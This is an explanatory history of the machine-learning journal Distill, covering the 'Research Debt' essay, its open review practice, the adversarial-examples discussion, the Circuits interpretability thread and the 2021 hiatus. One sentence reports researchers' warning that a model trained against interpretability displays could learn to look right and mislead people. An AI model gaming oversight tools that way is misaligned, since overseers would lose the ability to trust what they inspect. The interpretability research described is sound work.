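# The journal Distill: its "Research Debt" argument, its 2021 hiatus and its influence on circuits research

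## The founding of Distill and the argument of "Research Debt", 2016–2017

Distill was an online scientific journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, colleagues in Google's AI research group Google Brain, launched it in March 2017. It specialised in interactive research articles, published as web pages with diagrams that respond to the reader. The editors give its years of operation as 2016 to 2021 on the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, and call the hiatus that followed indefinite.

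Distill matters to AI safety mainly because a line of research into the workings of neural networks first appeared there. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights automatically over a great many examples, so nobody designs the method the finished network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method part by part. One of its basic objects of study is the circuit, a small group of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in Distill, gives the example of an image-recognition network in which units that respond to simple lines and rough curves feed into units that detect curves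 more exactly.

Researchers usually publish through peer review, in which an editor consults other specialists before deciding whether to accept a manuscript. Many in machine learning also post preprints, papers they put online themselves before any journal has accepted them. Both are normally PDFs, with fixed pages that look the same on a screen as on paper, and this format was the first thing Distill's founders wanted to change.

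### The launch

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the start-up investor Y Combinator announced the journal on 20 March 2017. In *Distill*, the post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) described a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, Y Combinator's research arm YC Research, "and others". They promised a journal, prizes for outstanding explanatory work, and software tools for building interactive articles. They acknowledged that machine learning already had plenty of journals and conferences, but said that none was devoted to explanation and visualization and that the existing ones could not publish interactive diagrams.

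Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at YC Research, had larger hopes for the format. In his own launch post, *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) wrote that "readers" was no longer a sufficient word, because people would work directly with the models on the page, changing them and testing hypotheses. He called this the ideal, aspirational form of a Distill article. What the journal offered at launch was more modest, though still unusual. In one article, readers could give a handwriting network a sample and watch its units' activity in real time.

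The steering committee included Nielsen, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017). Packt's *Google Distill* (2017) also lists two people from data visualization: Mike Bostock, who created the charting library d3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*.

The prize was legally separate from the journal and had its own endowment of $125,000, from which Distill announced awards of $10,000 each. The donors were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. The editors admitted in Distill (2018) that they had not yet awarded the first prize. AI safety was one of several motives from the beginning. Open Philanthropy filed its $25,000 share under risks from advanced AI. Its staff wrote in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*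 that they hoped a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems would make undesirable side effects less likely. They also thought that clear explanation might make the systems themselves more interpretable over time, but said this had little influence on their decision.

Distill's first issue is dated September 2016, half a year before the launch, and numbered Volume 1, Issue 9. *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a skeptical article on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, called the date odd. Distill had run informally for several months before its founders declared it a journal, as the editors noted in its 2018 update, and four articles came out in that period. The issue is numbered 9 for September because the editors matched issue numbers to calendar months, according to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*.

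In The Scholarly Kitchen, Kent Anderson questioned the founders' description of Distill as "an independent organization". He could find no record of a separate legal entity, and Google owned the web domain. In their guidance for authors, the editors made a narrower promise that did not depend on legal form. They offered a neutral platform for joint work, whereas outside contributors may get less of the credit when the work appears on someone's personal website.

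### The mountain and the debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) appeared two days after the launch and argued that a research field needs such a venue. Olah wrote most of the essay and Carter illustrated it. They compare research to a mountain. Newcomers must climb through everything earlier researchers have found before they can add to it, and each addition makes the climb longer for the next person. Mathematicians have been adding to their mountains for centuries, and no one can now climb them all. People tend to see the hardship as a measure of the field's achievements, or even as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter call the climb "a mountain of debt" rather than progress, and think first-rate tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make it far easier by serving as paths and staircases.

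*Research Debt* takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for the problems a team leaves itself for later when it writes software the quick way. Research debt is the work a field has left undone in explaining and digesting its ideas. *Research Debt* lists four forms of it. The most obvious is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and each reader has to struggle through a bad one. Undigested ideas are a deeper problem, because nobody has yet found the analogies and language that would make them simple. The third form is bad abstractions and notation, which people keep because they came first. Physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative. The last is noise, the flood of papers with no easy way to filter or summarize them, and *Research Debt* suggests that experts feel this one most.

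"Research Debt" adds that all of this is so normal that people mistake mediocre explanations for the best anyone can do. When they see an excellent one, they treat it as a miracle and draw no lesson from it.

### Interpretive labor and its arithmetic

The argument centers on a trade-off between the effort an author puts into explaining an idea and the effort readers need to understand it. Olah and Carter call this effort interpretive labor. They credit the term to a 2015 piece of that title by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who also commented on their draft, and to the anthropologist David Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules*.

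With one speaker and one listener, it may hardly matter who does the work. But most explanations go from one person to many, so the author has to do the work only once, while readers each have to do it separately. According to the essay, an average post on Olah's blog has more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total.

Within a research community everybody is both author and reader, and a footnote in the essay gives a formula for that case. Suppose that N people all want to understand one another's work. Each spends an amount of effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and an amount *b* on understanding each colleague's. The cost per person then grows as

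*a* + *b*N

or, since nobody has to study their own paper, *a* + *b*(N − 1) exactly. More effort on explaining raises *a* and lowers *b*. The first is a fixed charge. The second comes round again with every new colleague.

For example, in a hypothetical group where everyone writes in haste, each person might spend 10 hours on an explanation that takes each colleague 5 hours to understand. If everyone spent 50 hours instead, each colleague would need only 1 hour.

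| People in the group | Hours each, hasty writing | Hours each, careful writing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 + 5 × 4 = 30 | 50 + 1 × 4 = 54 |
| 11 | 10 + 5 × 10 = 60 | 50 + 1 × 10 = 60 |
| 100 | 10 + 5 × 99 = 505 | 50 + 1 × 99 = 149 |

Five close collaborators do better with quick notes. With 11 people, quick notes and careful writing take the same amount of time, and with 100, hasty writers spend more than three times as long as careful ones.

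Olah and Carter also claim that this trade-off determines how large a field can grow before it breaks up. With the same invented numbers, if nobody can spare more than 200 hours a year for writing up and reading, the hasty group can hold 39 people and the careful group 151. Beyond that size, people cope by specializing. They stop following most of their colleagues, it becomes harder to build on one another's work, and the field fragments.

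The formula is an illustration, and the essay contains no measurements of *a* or *b* for any actual field. Nor does anybody in a large field read everybody else. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the value of explaining a paper well depends on how many people need to understand it. With the invented numbers, the additional 40 hours of writing save an equal amount of reading time once ten people have read the paper. This supports distilling ideas that a whole field relies on, but gives little reason to polish a paper that only four people will read.

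The essay's notes on further reading point to the sixth section of *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where, by their summary, the mathematician William Thurston describes how he accidentally killed a field by drowning it in research debt.

### Why distillation is hard, and why few people do it

Olah and Carter use the term "research distillation" for refining and explaining ideas so that others can use them. They think this is more than polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea. Arabic numerals, which are not their example, represent the same numbers as Roman numerals but make long multiplication easy enough for a child. Such a change can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they argue that researchers have to do the work themselves rather than leave it to people who know the subject less well. Nor can a field rely on a single textbook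 author, who would not have the energy to rework every idea from scratch.

"Research Debt" calls abstractions, notation and pictures "user interfaces for ideas", and the founders drew on the work of people who had designed actual interfaces. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) built prototypes of what he called reactive documents. One describes a proposal to fund California's state parks by adding $18 to car registration bills. The reader drags the $18 up or down, and the sentences about the parks' budget and visitor numbers change to match. Olah and Carter credit Victor with the founding essay of this genre, and credit both him and Nielsen with ideas about how interactive media could help people think. Victor has since recommended Distill to his readers, but in a 2024 postscript he observes that almost all such articles teach, whereas he had wanted written arguments that a critical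 reader could rebut by altering the author's model.

One possible reason so few researchers distill is that those with dull or irreproducible results have an incentive to make them look difficult. Olah and Carter accept that this happens but doubt that it explains much. In their experience, good researchers are not like that, though they include a note that other fields may differ, "or I'm not cynical enough". They also reject the idea that researchers dislike the work. Many would love to do it, they say, but can't, because it takes energy away from producing results and offers no career path, no training and few role models. The underlying problem is that colleagues do not regard it as a real research contribution. The evidence for all this is the founders' own wide acquaintance with the field, not a survey.

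The arithmetic partly supports them, though they do not claim this support. If one member of the hasty group of 100 starts to write carefully, she spends 40 more hours writing. Her 99 colleagues save 4 hours each, or 396 in all, almost ten times the extra time she spends. Her own reading takes as long as before, so she loses time overall and might not bother, even if she has no bad motives.

### The case for a journal

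The founders expected a journal to bring researchers credit for explaining ideas. Universities reward publications, and someone who made a superb interactive explanation in 2016 had none to list unless they also wrote a conventional article around it. Distill's home page called such an article a "proxy paper". Writing one multiplied the effort and divided readers' attention. If a peer-reviewed journal published the explanation itself, the author could claim it like any other paper. Thurston had made a related complaint about mathematics, where he thought the strong emphasis on credit for theorems held back progress. He wanted to reduce that emphasis, while Olah and Carter proposed to extend credit to explanatory work.

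The founders therefore gave their unconventional journal the formal features of a conventional one. Nielsen mentioned its serial number (ISSN), its registration with CrossRef, which assigns permanent identifiers to articles, and its presence in Google Scholar, which would help authors receive academic credit. Anderson objected in The Scholarly Kitchen that getting an ISSN is a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete, and that machine learning already had plenty of journals. The founders had a fair answer to the second point, since none of those journals could run an interactive diagram. But Anderson was right that registration makes an article countable and cannot make a hiring committee respect it. The founders were guessing that committees would, and the editors later wrote in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed this.

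### Objections to the essay

A clear explanation can also be wrong. The formula doesn't distinguish truths that are easy to understand from errors that are easy to understand, and the errors will spread just as fast. Mathematicians had already debated a similar issue. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's, answered him in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they thought he was describing the kind of understanding that a teacher wants for students and had turned the discussion away from the reliability of the published record.

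Olah and Carter's partial reply is that being unable to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it, so writing the explanation tests the author. This test helps readers less when the author is both fluent and mistaken, and Victor has a better answer for that case. One of his examples is an interactive version of a textbook passage on an audio filter. By moving the controls, a reader can see that the stated formula for the filter's frequency is only an approximation, which the passage does not mention, and can find out roughly where it holds. Such an interactive article is easier to understand, and its errors are easier to find. Readers have this protection only where the author has put the real model on the page, rather than a diagram that merely moves.

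Lucy Keer, who had turned away from academic physics after her thesis, raised a different point in June 2017 in *Research debt, double distilled*. She agreed with nearly all of the essay and wished for the same thing in physics. She described distillers as people who, instead of climbing, cross the same ground again and again because they want to understand it, and who disappear from any institution that rewards only speed to the summit. Her reservation was that this habit goes deeper than refining existing ideas and is "a valid route to original research in itself". *Research Debt* partly supports her point by saying that a good explanation transforms its idea, but it also lists the distiller as a separate role, beside the theoretician and the experimentalist. The journal did not enforce this division, and Nielsen announced on the first day that it would publish original research as well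 as exposition.

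## How Distill published, and how it became the outlet for circuits research, 2017–2021

Looking back on their first year, Distill's editors named Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) as one of the best examples of what they wanted from an article. It explains momentum, a way of speeding up the training of neural networks.

### One article: "Why Momentum Really Works"

The basic method of training is gradient descent, which works out the slope of the network's error at the current weights and takes a step downhill. It is slow when the error has the shape of a long, narrow valley, because steps short enough not to overshoot the steep sides make little progress along the floor. Momentum is a small change that carries part of the earlier movement over into each new step. With *w* for the weights and ∇*f*(*w*) for the slope, the rule is

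*z*ₖ₊₁ = *βz*ₖ + ∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − *αz*ₖ₊₁

where *α* is the step size and *β* is the share of past movement that carries over. Setting *β* to zero gives plain gradient descent.

A contour map at the top of the page has one control for *α* and another for *β*, initially set to 0.02 and 0.99. Moving them changes the path from the starting point to the minimum. The reader can see momentum produce oscillations, although it is usually said to smooth them out. Further down, Goh splits the error into three parts with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the reader can adjust the controls and watch each part shrink at a different pace. If *κ* is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, then plain gradient descent at its best setting multiplies the slowest part of the error by (*κ* − 1)/(*κ* + 1) at each step, which leaves 98 percent of it. With momentum, the long-run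 figure is (√*κ* − 1)/(√*κ* + 1), or 82 percent, so one step reduces the error about as much as ten steps without momentum.

Another diagram plots the first 50 steps for a chain of 25 weights, all starting at zero, in which each weight affects only its neighbors and a pull acts on the first. A triangular region stays at zero however the reader sets the controls, because the pull can travel only one place along the chain per step. Goh develops this into a proof that no method in a large family, including most of those in common use, can beat momentum's rate on this kind of problem. Readers who have tried and failed to remove the triangle have some reason to believe the result before they reach the proof.

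In their 2018 update, the editors of Distill reported that building the diagrams also showed Goh where his own thinking was incomplete, because momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". The eigenvalues here are the curvatures. Without momentum, each part of the error shrinks at a rate that depends on its curvature. With momentum, over a wide range of settings, parts with quite different curvatures all shrink by the same factor, √*β*, at each step. This is one author's experience as his editors told it, but it fits Olah and Carter's earlier argument that explaining an idea well often changes it.

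Carter completely redesigned many of his diagrams, Olah edited everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations, and Nielsen supplied the title. The editors warned later authors that an article often took more than 100 hours, and for a time they spent many hours on each one themselves.

Some later articles came with notebooks, web pages where readers can run and change the code behind a diagram. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) promised in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's open-source blog, that this took one click and no setup. Distill reported that by August 2018 more than 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3 percent of those who had viewed those articles, which implies some 200,000 viewers. The editors did not report how many of the 6,000 tried their own experiments.

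### Review in the open

The written rules Distill used from August 2018 borrowed heavily from software development. An author wrote the article as a web page, put the files in a repository on GitHub, where programmers store code and track changes, and emailed the editors. The repository could stay private at first. An editor took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether the submission looked like a fit. Editors considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood. If the article looked like a fit, the editor brought in outside reviewers, and this stage lasted about one to three months. Reviewers wrote their comments in the repository's issue tracker, where programmers normally report bugs.

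When Distill published an article, it took over the article's repository and made it public, including the reviews. If an article was rejected, its author could keep the reviews private. After publication, readers could open their own issues, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors might display it in the article's margin. When an editor was also an author, an outside researcher served as acting editor.

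The momentum article, which predates this version of the rules, illustrates what such review could catch. Matt Hoffman signed his review, and the other reviewer, who was anonymous, found two substantial errors in the manuscript. After publication, one reader, Osemwaro Pedro, spotted an off-by-one error in an equation, and another, Dan Schmidt, corrected the typography and grammar throughout. At least one mistake remained, in a footnote that gives the shared factor √*β* as 2√*β*. With *β* at 0.99, this would mean an error that nearly doubles at every step.

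Distill's reviewers worked from a two-page worksheet with three headings: "Advancing the Dialogue", "Outstanding Communication" and "Scientific Correctness & Integrity". Under the first, they said what kind of contribution the article made, and a better explanation of a known result counted as one. They rated its significance relative to its length, so a short article on a narrow subject could do well. Under the second, they rated the structure, prose and diagrams, and how readable the article was given the difficulty of its topic. Under the third, they answered questions such as "Does the article critically evaluate its limitations?" They also assessed how easily a lay person would understand those limitations, and how easy the results would be to replicate or falsify.

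Distill's reviewers gave eleven scores from 1 to 5, including five for communication and five for correctness and integrity. The correctness and integrity scores partly address the worry that a journal devoted to clear writing would spread well-explained mistakes, but they depended on reviewers having the time and knowledge to check.

Like many journals, Distill also refused work that was identical or substantially similar to something published elsewhere. The editors wanted researchers to regard Distill as a primary publication, and feared that it would come to look like the "accompanying blog post" for a conventional paper. Researchers who wanted both a conference paper and a Distill article therefore had to make the two substantially different, which was close to the double work the founders had set out to abolish. Publishing only in Distill avoided this but meant taking a risk on the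 journal's reputation.

### The discussion article of 2019

In August 2019 the editors tried publishing criticism as an article in its own right. The idea came from Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who discussed other people's papers on his blog. They chose a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. Many researchers thought of them as a defect that better training would remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed them to "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict what is in a picture but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans.

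Their most striking experiment used a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a network misclassified it as the next class on the list, then labeled it as that class. An altered dog, for example, was labeled "frog". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabeled. Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 44 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained information that helps identify the classes in unaltered photographs.

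In 2019, Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues), which contains six comments on the paper from six researchers and the authors' replies. Some of the six were already working on the paper's results, and the editors approached others for their expertise. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially skeptical, each independently rebuilt the mislabeling experiment and got it to work. According to the discussion, none of the commenters reported a failed replication.

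In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested a rival explanation, that the alterations had let in faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple classifier on such features alone. It scored 23.5 percent on a version of the data with random false labels, so visible features explained part of the original result for that version. On the version where each false label was the next class on the list, it scored only 6.8 percent, worse than guessing. The original authors replied that they had designed the second version to rule out this explanation.

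The sharpest challenge, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), disputed the paper's title. Nakkiran built image alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task.

| Method of altering the images | Fools the network under attack | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the altered, relabeled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
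| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's images fooled their target almost every time and taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. These adversarial examples were just bugs.

In the other comments, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes, and Goh's second comment explored what non-robust features might look like in simple linear models. Reiichiro Nakano found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples were better at redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that the field should worry about more kinds of changes to inputs than tiny, deliberate ones.

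Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered every comment and ran new experiments for some of them. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they listed two claims they had not meant to make: that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and that they come purely from the data. They promised to say so explicitly in the paper. Nakkiran's result did not refute their main thesis, that fixing bugs would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples. But readers who had taken the title literally could now see the authors' own correction next to the experiment that prompted it. Conventional peer review seldom lets readers see such an exchange. Olah, who edited the exchange, was not entirely independent, since he had also encouraged Nakkiran's work and commented on his draft.

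### From pictures of neurons to circuits

Distill's interpretability articles began with features that people can recognize, whereas the argument over adversarial examples concerned features that networks use but people cannot see. Most of the articles studied the same network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won a leading image-recognition contest in 2014.

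*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gave researchers a practical way to picture what activates a neuron. A program starts with random noise, calculates how to change the pixels to make the neuron more active, changes them slightly, and repeats. The idea dated from 2009, but on its own it tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns, which are closely related to adversarial examples. The article compared the remedies and found that simple ones work well, such as shifting or rotating the image a little before each step. It also showed why it is useful to generate several different pictures per neuron. One neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until a more varied set of pictures suggested that it responded mostly to fur. It was also activated by a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which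 led Olah and his colleagues to doubt that single neurons were the right unit of study.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined these pictures with estimates of how much each neuron contributes to the network's answer. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, readers could see that the network had detected floppy ears, where in the image it had detected them, and how far this favored "Labrador" over other classes. The article discusses whether such displays should be trusted and acknowledges recent evidence that many methods of estimating contributions were unreliable. Olah and colleagues hoped that people might one day use these displays to train models to make the right decisions for the right reasons, but warned that a model trained this way could learn to look right in the display and so mislead people. Because two of the authors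 edited the journal, Gilmer served as acting editor for the article.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) moved from single images to a map of what a whole layer represents. They took one set of neuron activities from each of a million photographs, placed similar sets near one another, and drew a picture for the average of each small area. Using the map, they could predict some of the network's mistakes. For example, adding a picture of a baseball could change the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The map covers only combinations of activity that occur in the sampled photographs.

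All three articles show what different parts of a network respond to. They don't explain how the network computes those responses from its weights, which is the subject of the Circuits thread.

### The Circuits thread

By the time the thread began in March 2020, Olah and Carter were working at OpenAI. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, which the thread's introduction describes as a large number that a group effort could still tackle. The plan was to go through them one by one. Conventional papers suit such work badly because a finding may concern only a single circuit or a small family of neurons, which is too little for a full article and of little interest without related findings. In a thread, each finding could be a short article that linked to the others and relied on them for background. The format also addressed the editors' worry, expressed in 2018, that their high standards might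 encourage authors to hold back early results.

Threads had lighter rules than the rest of the journal. The editors asked readers to treat the contents as early, exploratory research. Anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel, and researchers who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if those researchers disagreed. The editors planned to try two threads and then reconsider, and said the format might turn out to be terrible. Anthropic's interpretability team later adopted the format for its own website.

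The opening article, "Zoom In", put forward three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and researchers can study both rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

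"Zoom In" modeled its list of claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but "Zoom In" argues that a strong claim is worth stating even at that risk.

Their curve detectors illustrate the second claim. Each of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A full detector has 25 weights for each cruder curve detector in an earlier layer, one for each position in a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the weights are large and positive along the arc of a curve, and zero or slightly negative around it. The full detector therefore becomes active when the crude one finds pieces of curve all along the arc. When the crude detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending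 the wrong way suppresses the response. Detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

"Zoom In" offers seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For example, when the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of them, its activity faded and the next neuron in the family became active. In the most demanding test, they set all the weights by hand, following their own description of the circuit. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the description had missed something important. A later article in the thread reports this reconstruction in detail. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand many of the smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

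The evidence for the other claims was weaker. For the third, Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and one other family of simple features in several image-recognition networks, evidence they described as anecdotal. Neurons like the one for cats and cars were a difficulty for the first claim. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, since a network can keep cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition makes circuits much harder to read, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

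The editors had invited specialists in neighboring fields to publish critical commentary between the articles, but all nine entries on the thread's page are articles by the participants. The participants did receive criticism. "Zoom In" thanks neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in its methods and credits Brian Wandell with stressing the importance of studying whole families of neurons. But readers saw only the result of that advice, whereas the discussion article had shown them the argument itself. This mattered more in a thread, where the authors themselves largely decided what to include.

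In March 2021, a month before the last article in the thread, Distill published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) after review by three anonymous referees. The paper extended this way of working to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text together. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers could get the model to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, also reports that the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none, although CLIP could often identify photographs taken in the city. They suspected that the model stored the information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

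## Criticism, overwork and the decision to stop, 2018–2021

By June 2018, Distill had published ten articles, four in 2016, five in 2017 and one in 2018. That month Kent Anderson, a former publisher of the journal *Science*, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill had had 26 authors. Google employed 21 of them, and 12 were editors of the journal. Anderson found it tempting to write Distill off as "a corporate vanity journal".

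### Anderson's count

Anderson counted authorships rather than people, so someone who wrote six articles counts six times. Three editors account for the 12 editor authorships. Olah had six, Carter five, and Arvind Satyanarayan one, and Satyanarayan became an editor only two months after his article came out. Distill's own list has 28 authorships for the ten articles, slightly more than Anderson counted, and they belong to 15 people. Editors were therefore a fifth of the authors, not nearly half as he wrote. However, Olah or Carter co-wrote seven of the ten articles on that list, which looks worse for the journal than any of Anderson's figures.

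Anderson emailed the editors and an advisory board member to ask why the journal existed, and nobody answered. He guessed, without direct evidence, that Google kept its name off Distill because openly running a journal would make it a media company, with a publisher's legal liabilities. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had long published their own journals, he replied that those journals carried their companies' names. He advised the editors to move Distill out of the company where they worked and give it an editorial board and management.

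Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, answered that researchers already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. Distill's readers may have taken it seriously, but that doesn't answer Anderson's question about who decided what went into the journal.

A year earlier, another outsider had raised a more practical worry, about the journal's funding. *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?*, a friendly post of May 2017 on the blog dshr.org, pointed out that Distill charged authors nothing and gave them expert help with their diagrams, but did not explain who paid. The blogger presumed that Google and Y Combinator did, thought this could compromise the editors' independence, and doubted whether the journal could last. The editors were in fact providing the expert help themselves, unpaid.

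### The reforms of August 2018

The editors reviewed their record on 14 August 2018. By then, Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. The papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put the journal in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work.

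Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors had been teaching them, which took 20 to 80 hours per article. All the editors were volunteers with research jobs. The time was well spent by the reasoning of "Research Debt". A million readers for 12 papers is roughly 83,000 per paper, so saving each reader three and a half seconds makes up for 80 hours of an editor's time. But none of the saved time went to the editors, who reported being severely over capacity. Some authors suffered too, because an editor who had coached an author for weeks then had to decide whether to accept the article, which sometimes made the review slow and indecisive.

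The editors therefore stopped promising mentorship. They also changed how they handled conflicts of interest, which were common because few machine-learning researchers worked in this style and many of them knew one another. Previously, the editors had asked steering committee members to find an independent editor each time. Under the new rules, they could appoint any suitable researcher at arm's length from the authors, and would name that person if the article was published. Finally, they wanted to add more editors, beginning with Satyanarayan and eventually including people from other disciplines.

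Using an acting editor addressed part of Anderson's criticism, because authors no longer decided on their own articles. But the regular editors still chose the acting editor, and the journal stayed as close to Google as before. The plan to recruit editors was also difficult, because a new editor needed the same unusual mix of skills that authors lacked and would be unpaid.

Sam Greydanus, who wrote an article with Olah about how programs learn to predict rewards, reported in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) that he had deleted his whole draft and started again a couple of times. He told prospective authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. He advised them to write for a smart undergraduate, whereas he wrote his conference papers as if for one of his professors. He still recommended the experience and thought it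 had made him a better researcher. He said the editors had spent a lot of time teaching him, which suggests that they kept mentoring after they had withdrawn their promise to do so.

### The prize nobody won

The editors had planned to choose the first prizewinners by the end of February 2018. In August they had 59 submissions but had not chosen a winner. Several submissions were lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge them. They admitted they had been perfectionists and said they would try to make the award by Thanksgiving.

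The prize appears never to have been awarded. As late as September 2026, Distill's prize page listed no winner and still described the terms in the future tense. Open Philanthropy, which administered the prize, reports no award on its page about the grant, and the editors did not mention the prize when they closed the journal. These pages also do not show what happened to the $125,000. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff estimated a 10 percent chance that the prize would not go ahead without their money.

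Anderson had wondered how a prize could work when so many of the journal's authors were also its editors. He had misunderstood the terms, since work published anywhere was eligible and articles in Distill had no advantage. The prize failed and the journal was struggling because a few busy people had set themselves a standard they did not have time to apply.

### Giving up on credit

On 2 July 2021 the editors stopped taking submissions and announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely. They explained the decision in an essay drafted by Olah, Nick Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam. In it, the editors acknowledge that they were tired, but they also argue that a journal had been the wrong form for what they wanted to do. They begin by questioning the theory that a journal would bring authors academic credit.

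They gave two reasons for abandoning the theory. One was that publication in Distill made little difference to how institutions judged unconventional work. Liberal institutions took a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not, even when it appeared in a journal. If so, a journal helps only authors at institutions that would accept such work but insist on peer review.

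The editors did not say how many institutions they had in mind, and cited no hiring or promotion decisions. Distill had also been a poor test of the theory. It was meant to help academics, but by Anderson's count about four-fifths of the authorships in its first two years belonged to people at Google, whose careers depended less on publication lists. The editors may well have been right about universities, but they had seen rather few cases.

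Their other reason was that the main obstacle had been the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skill required, not the lack of a venue. This reason has better evidence, since the journal had plenty of readers and a good reputation from early on but published only 12 papers in its first two years. Greydanus's estimate also supports it. If an article takes twice as long as a conference paper and counts as one publication, a researcher who needs publications will write two conference papers, however respectable the journal.

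But the same example shows that effort and credit are connected. A university that valued one interactive article as highly as two papers would remove the disadvantage and give people a reason to learn design. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Hamidah Oderinwale (2025) still regards credit as essential. She argues that academics are too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so a platform that ignores this will mainly attract people outside academia. Her proposals include citation counts adjusted for the type of work, and studies of how much readers' comprehension improves, which could persuade universities and funders to pay. Distill's editors had reported readers, views and citations in 2018, but these don't measure comprehension.

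Distill's editors credited its success to things other than its formal status as a journal: the mentoring, the free template for building articles, the excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and the encouragement and community it gave to authors. They thought the journal structure limited all of this more than it helped.

### Mentors, authors and judges

The editors now said that mentoring was the journal's largest function but that a journal was a bad way to provide it. A good mentor chooses a few people with similar interests and joins them early, but an editor works with whoever submits, usually after the article's foundations are fixed, which is too late for the most useful advice. The editor may also have to reject the article after championing its author for weeks.

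Editors who mentored authors could also end up doing as much work as a co-author, and some authors offered them co-authorship. The editors thought this would be a healthy reward for tens of hours of help. But an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article, and even if a colleague took over, critics could complain that Distill had published another article by one of its editors.

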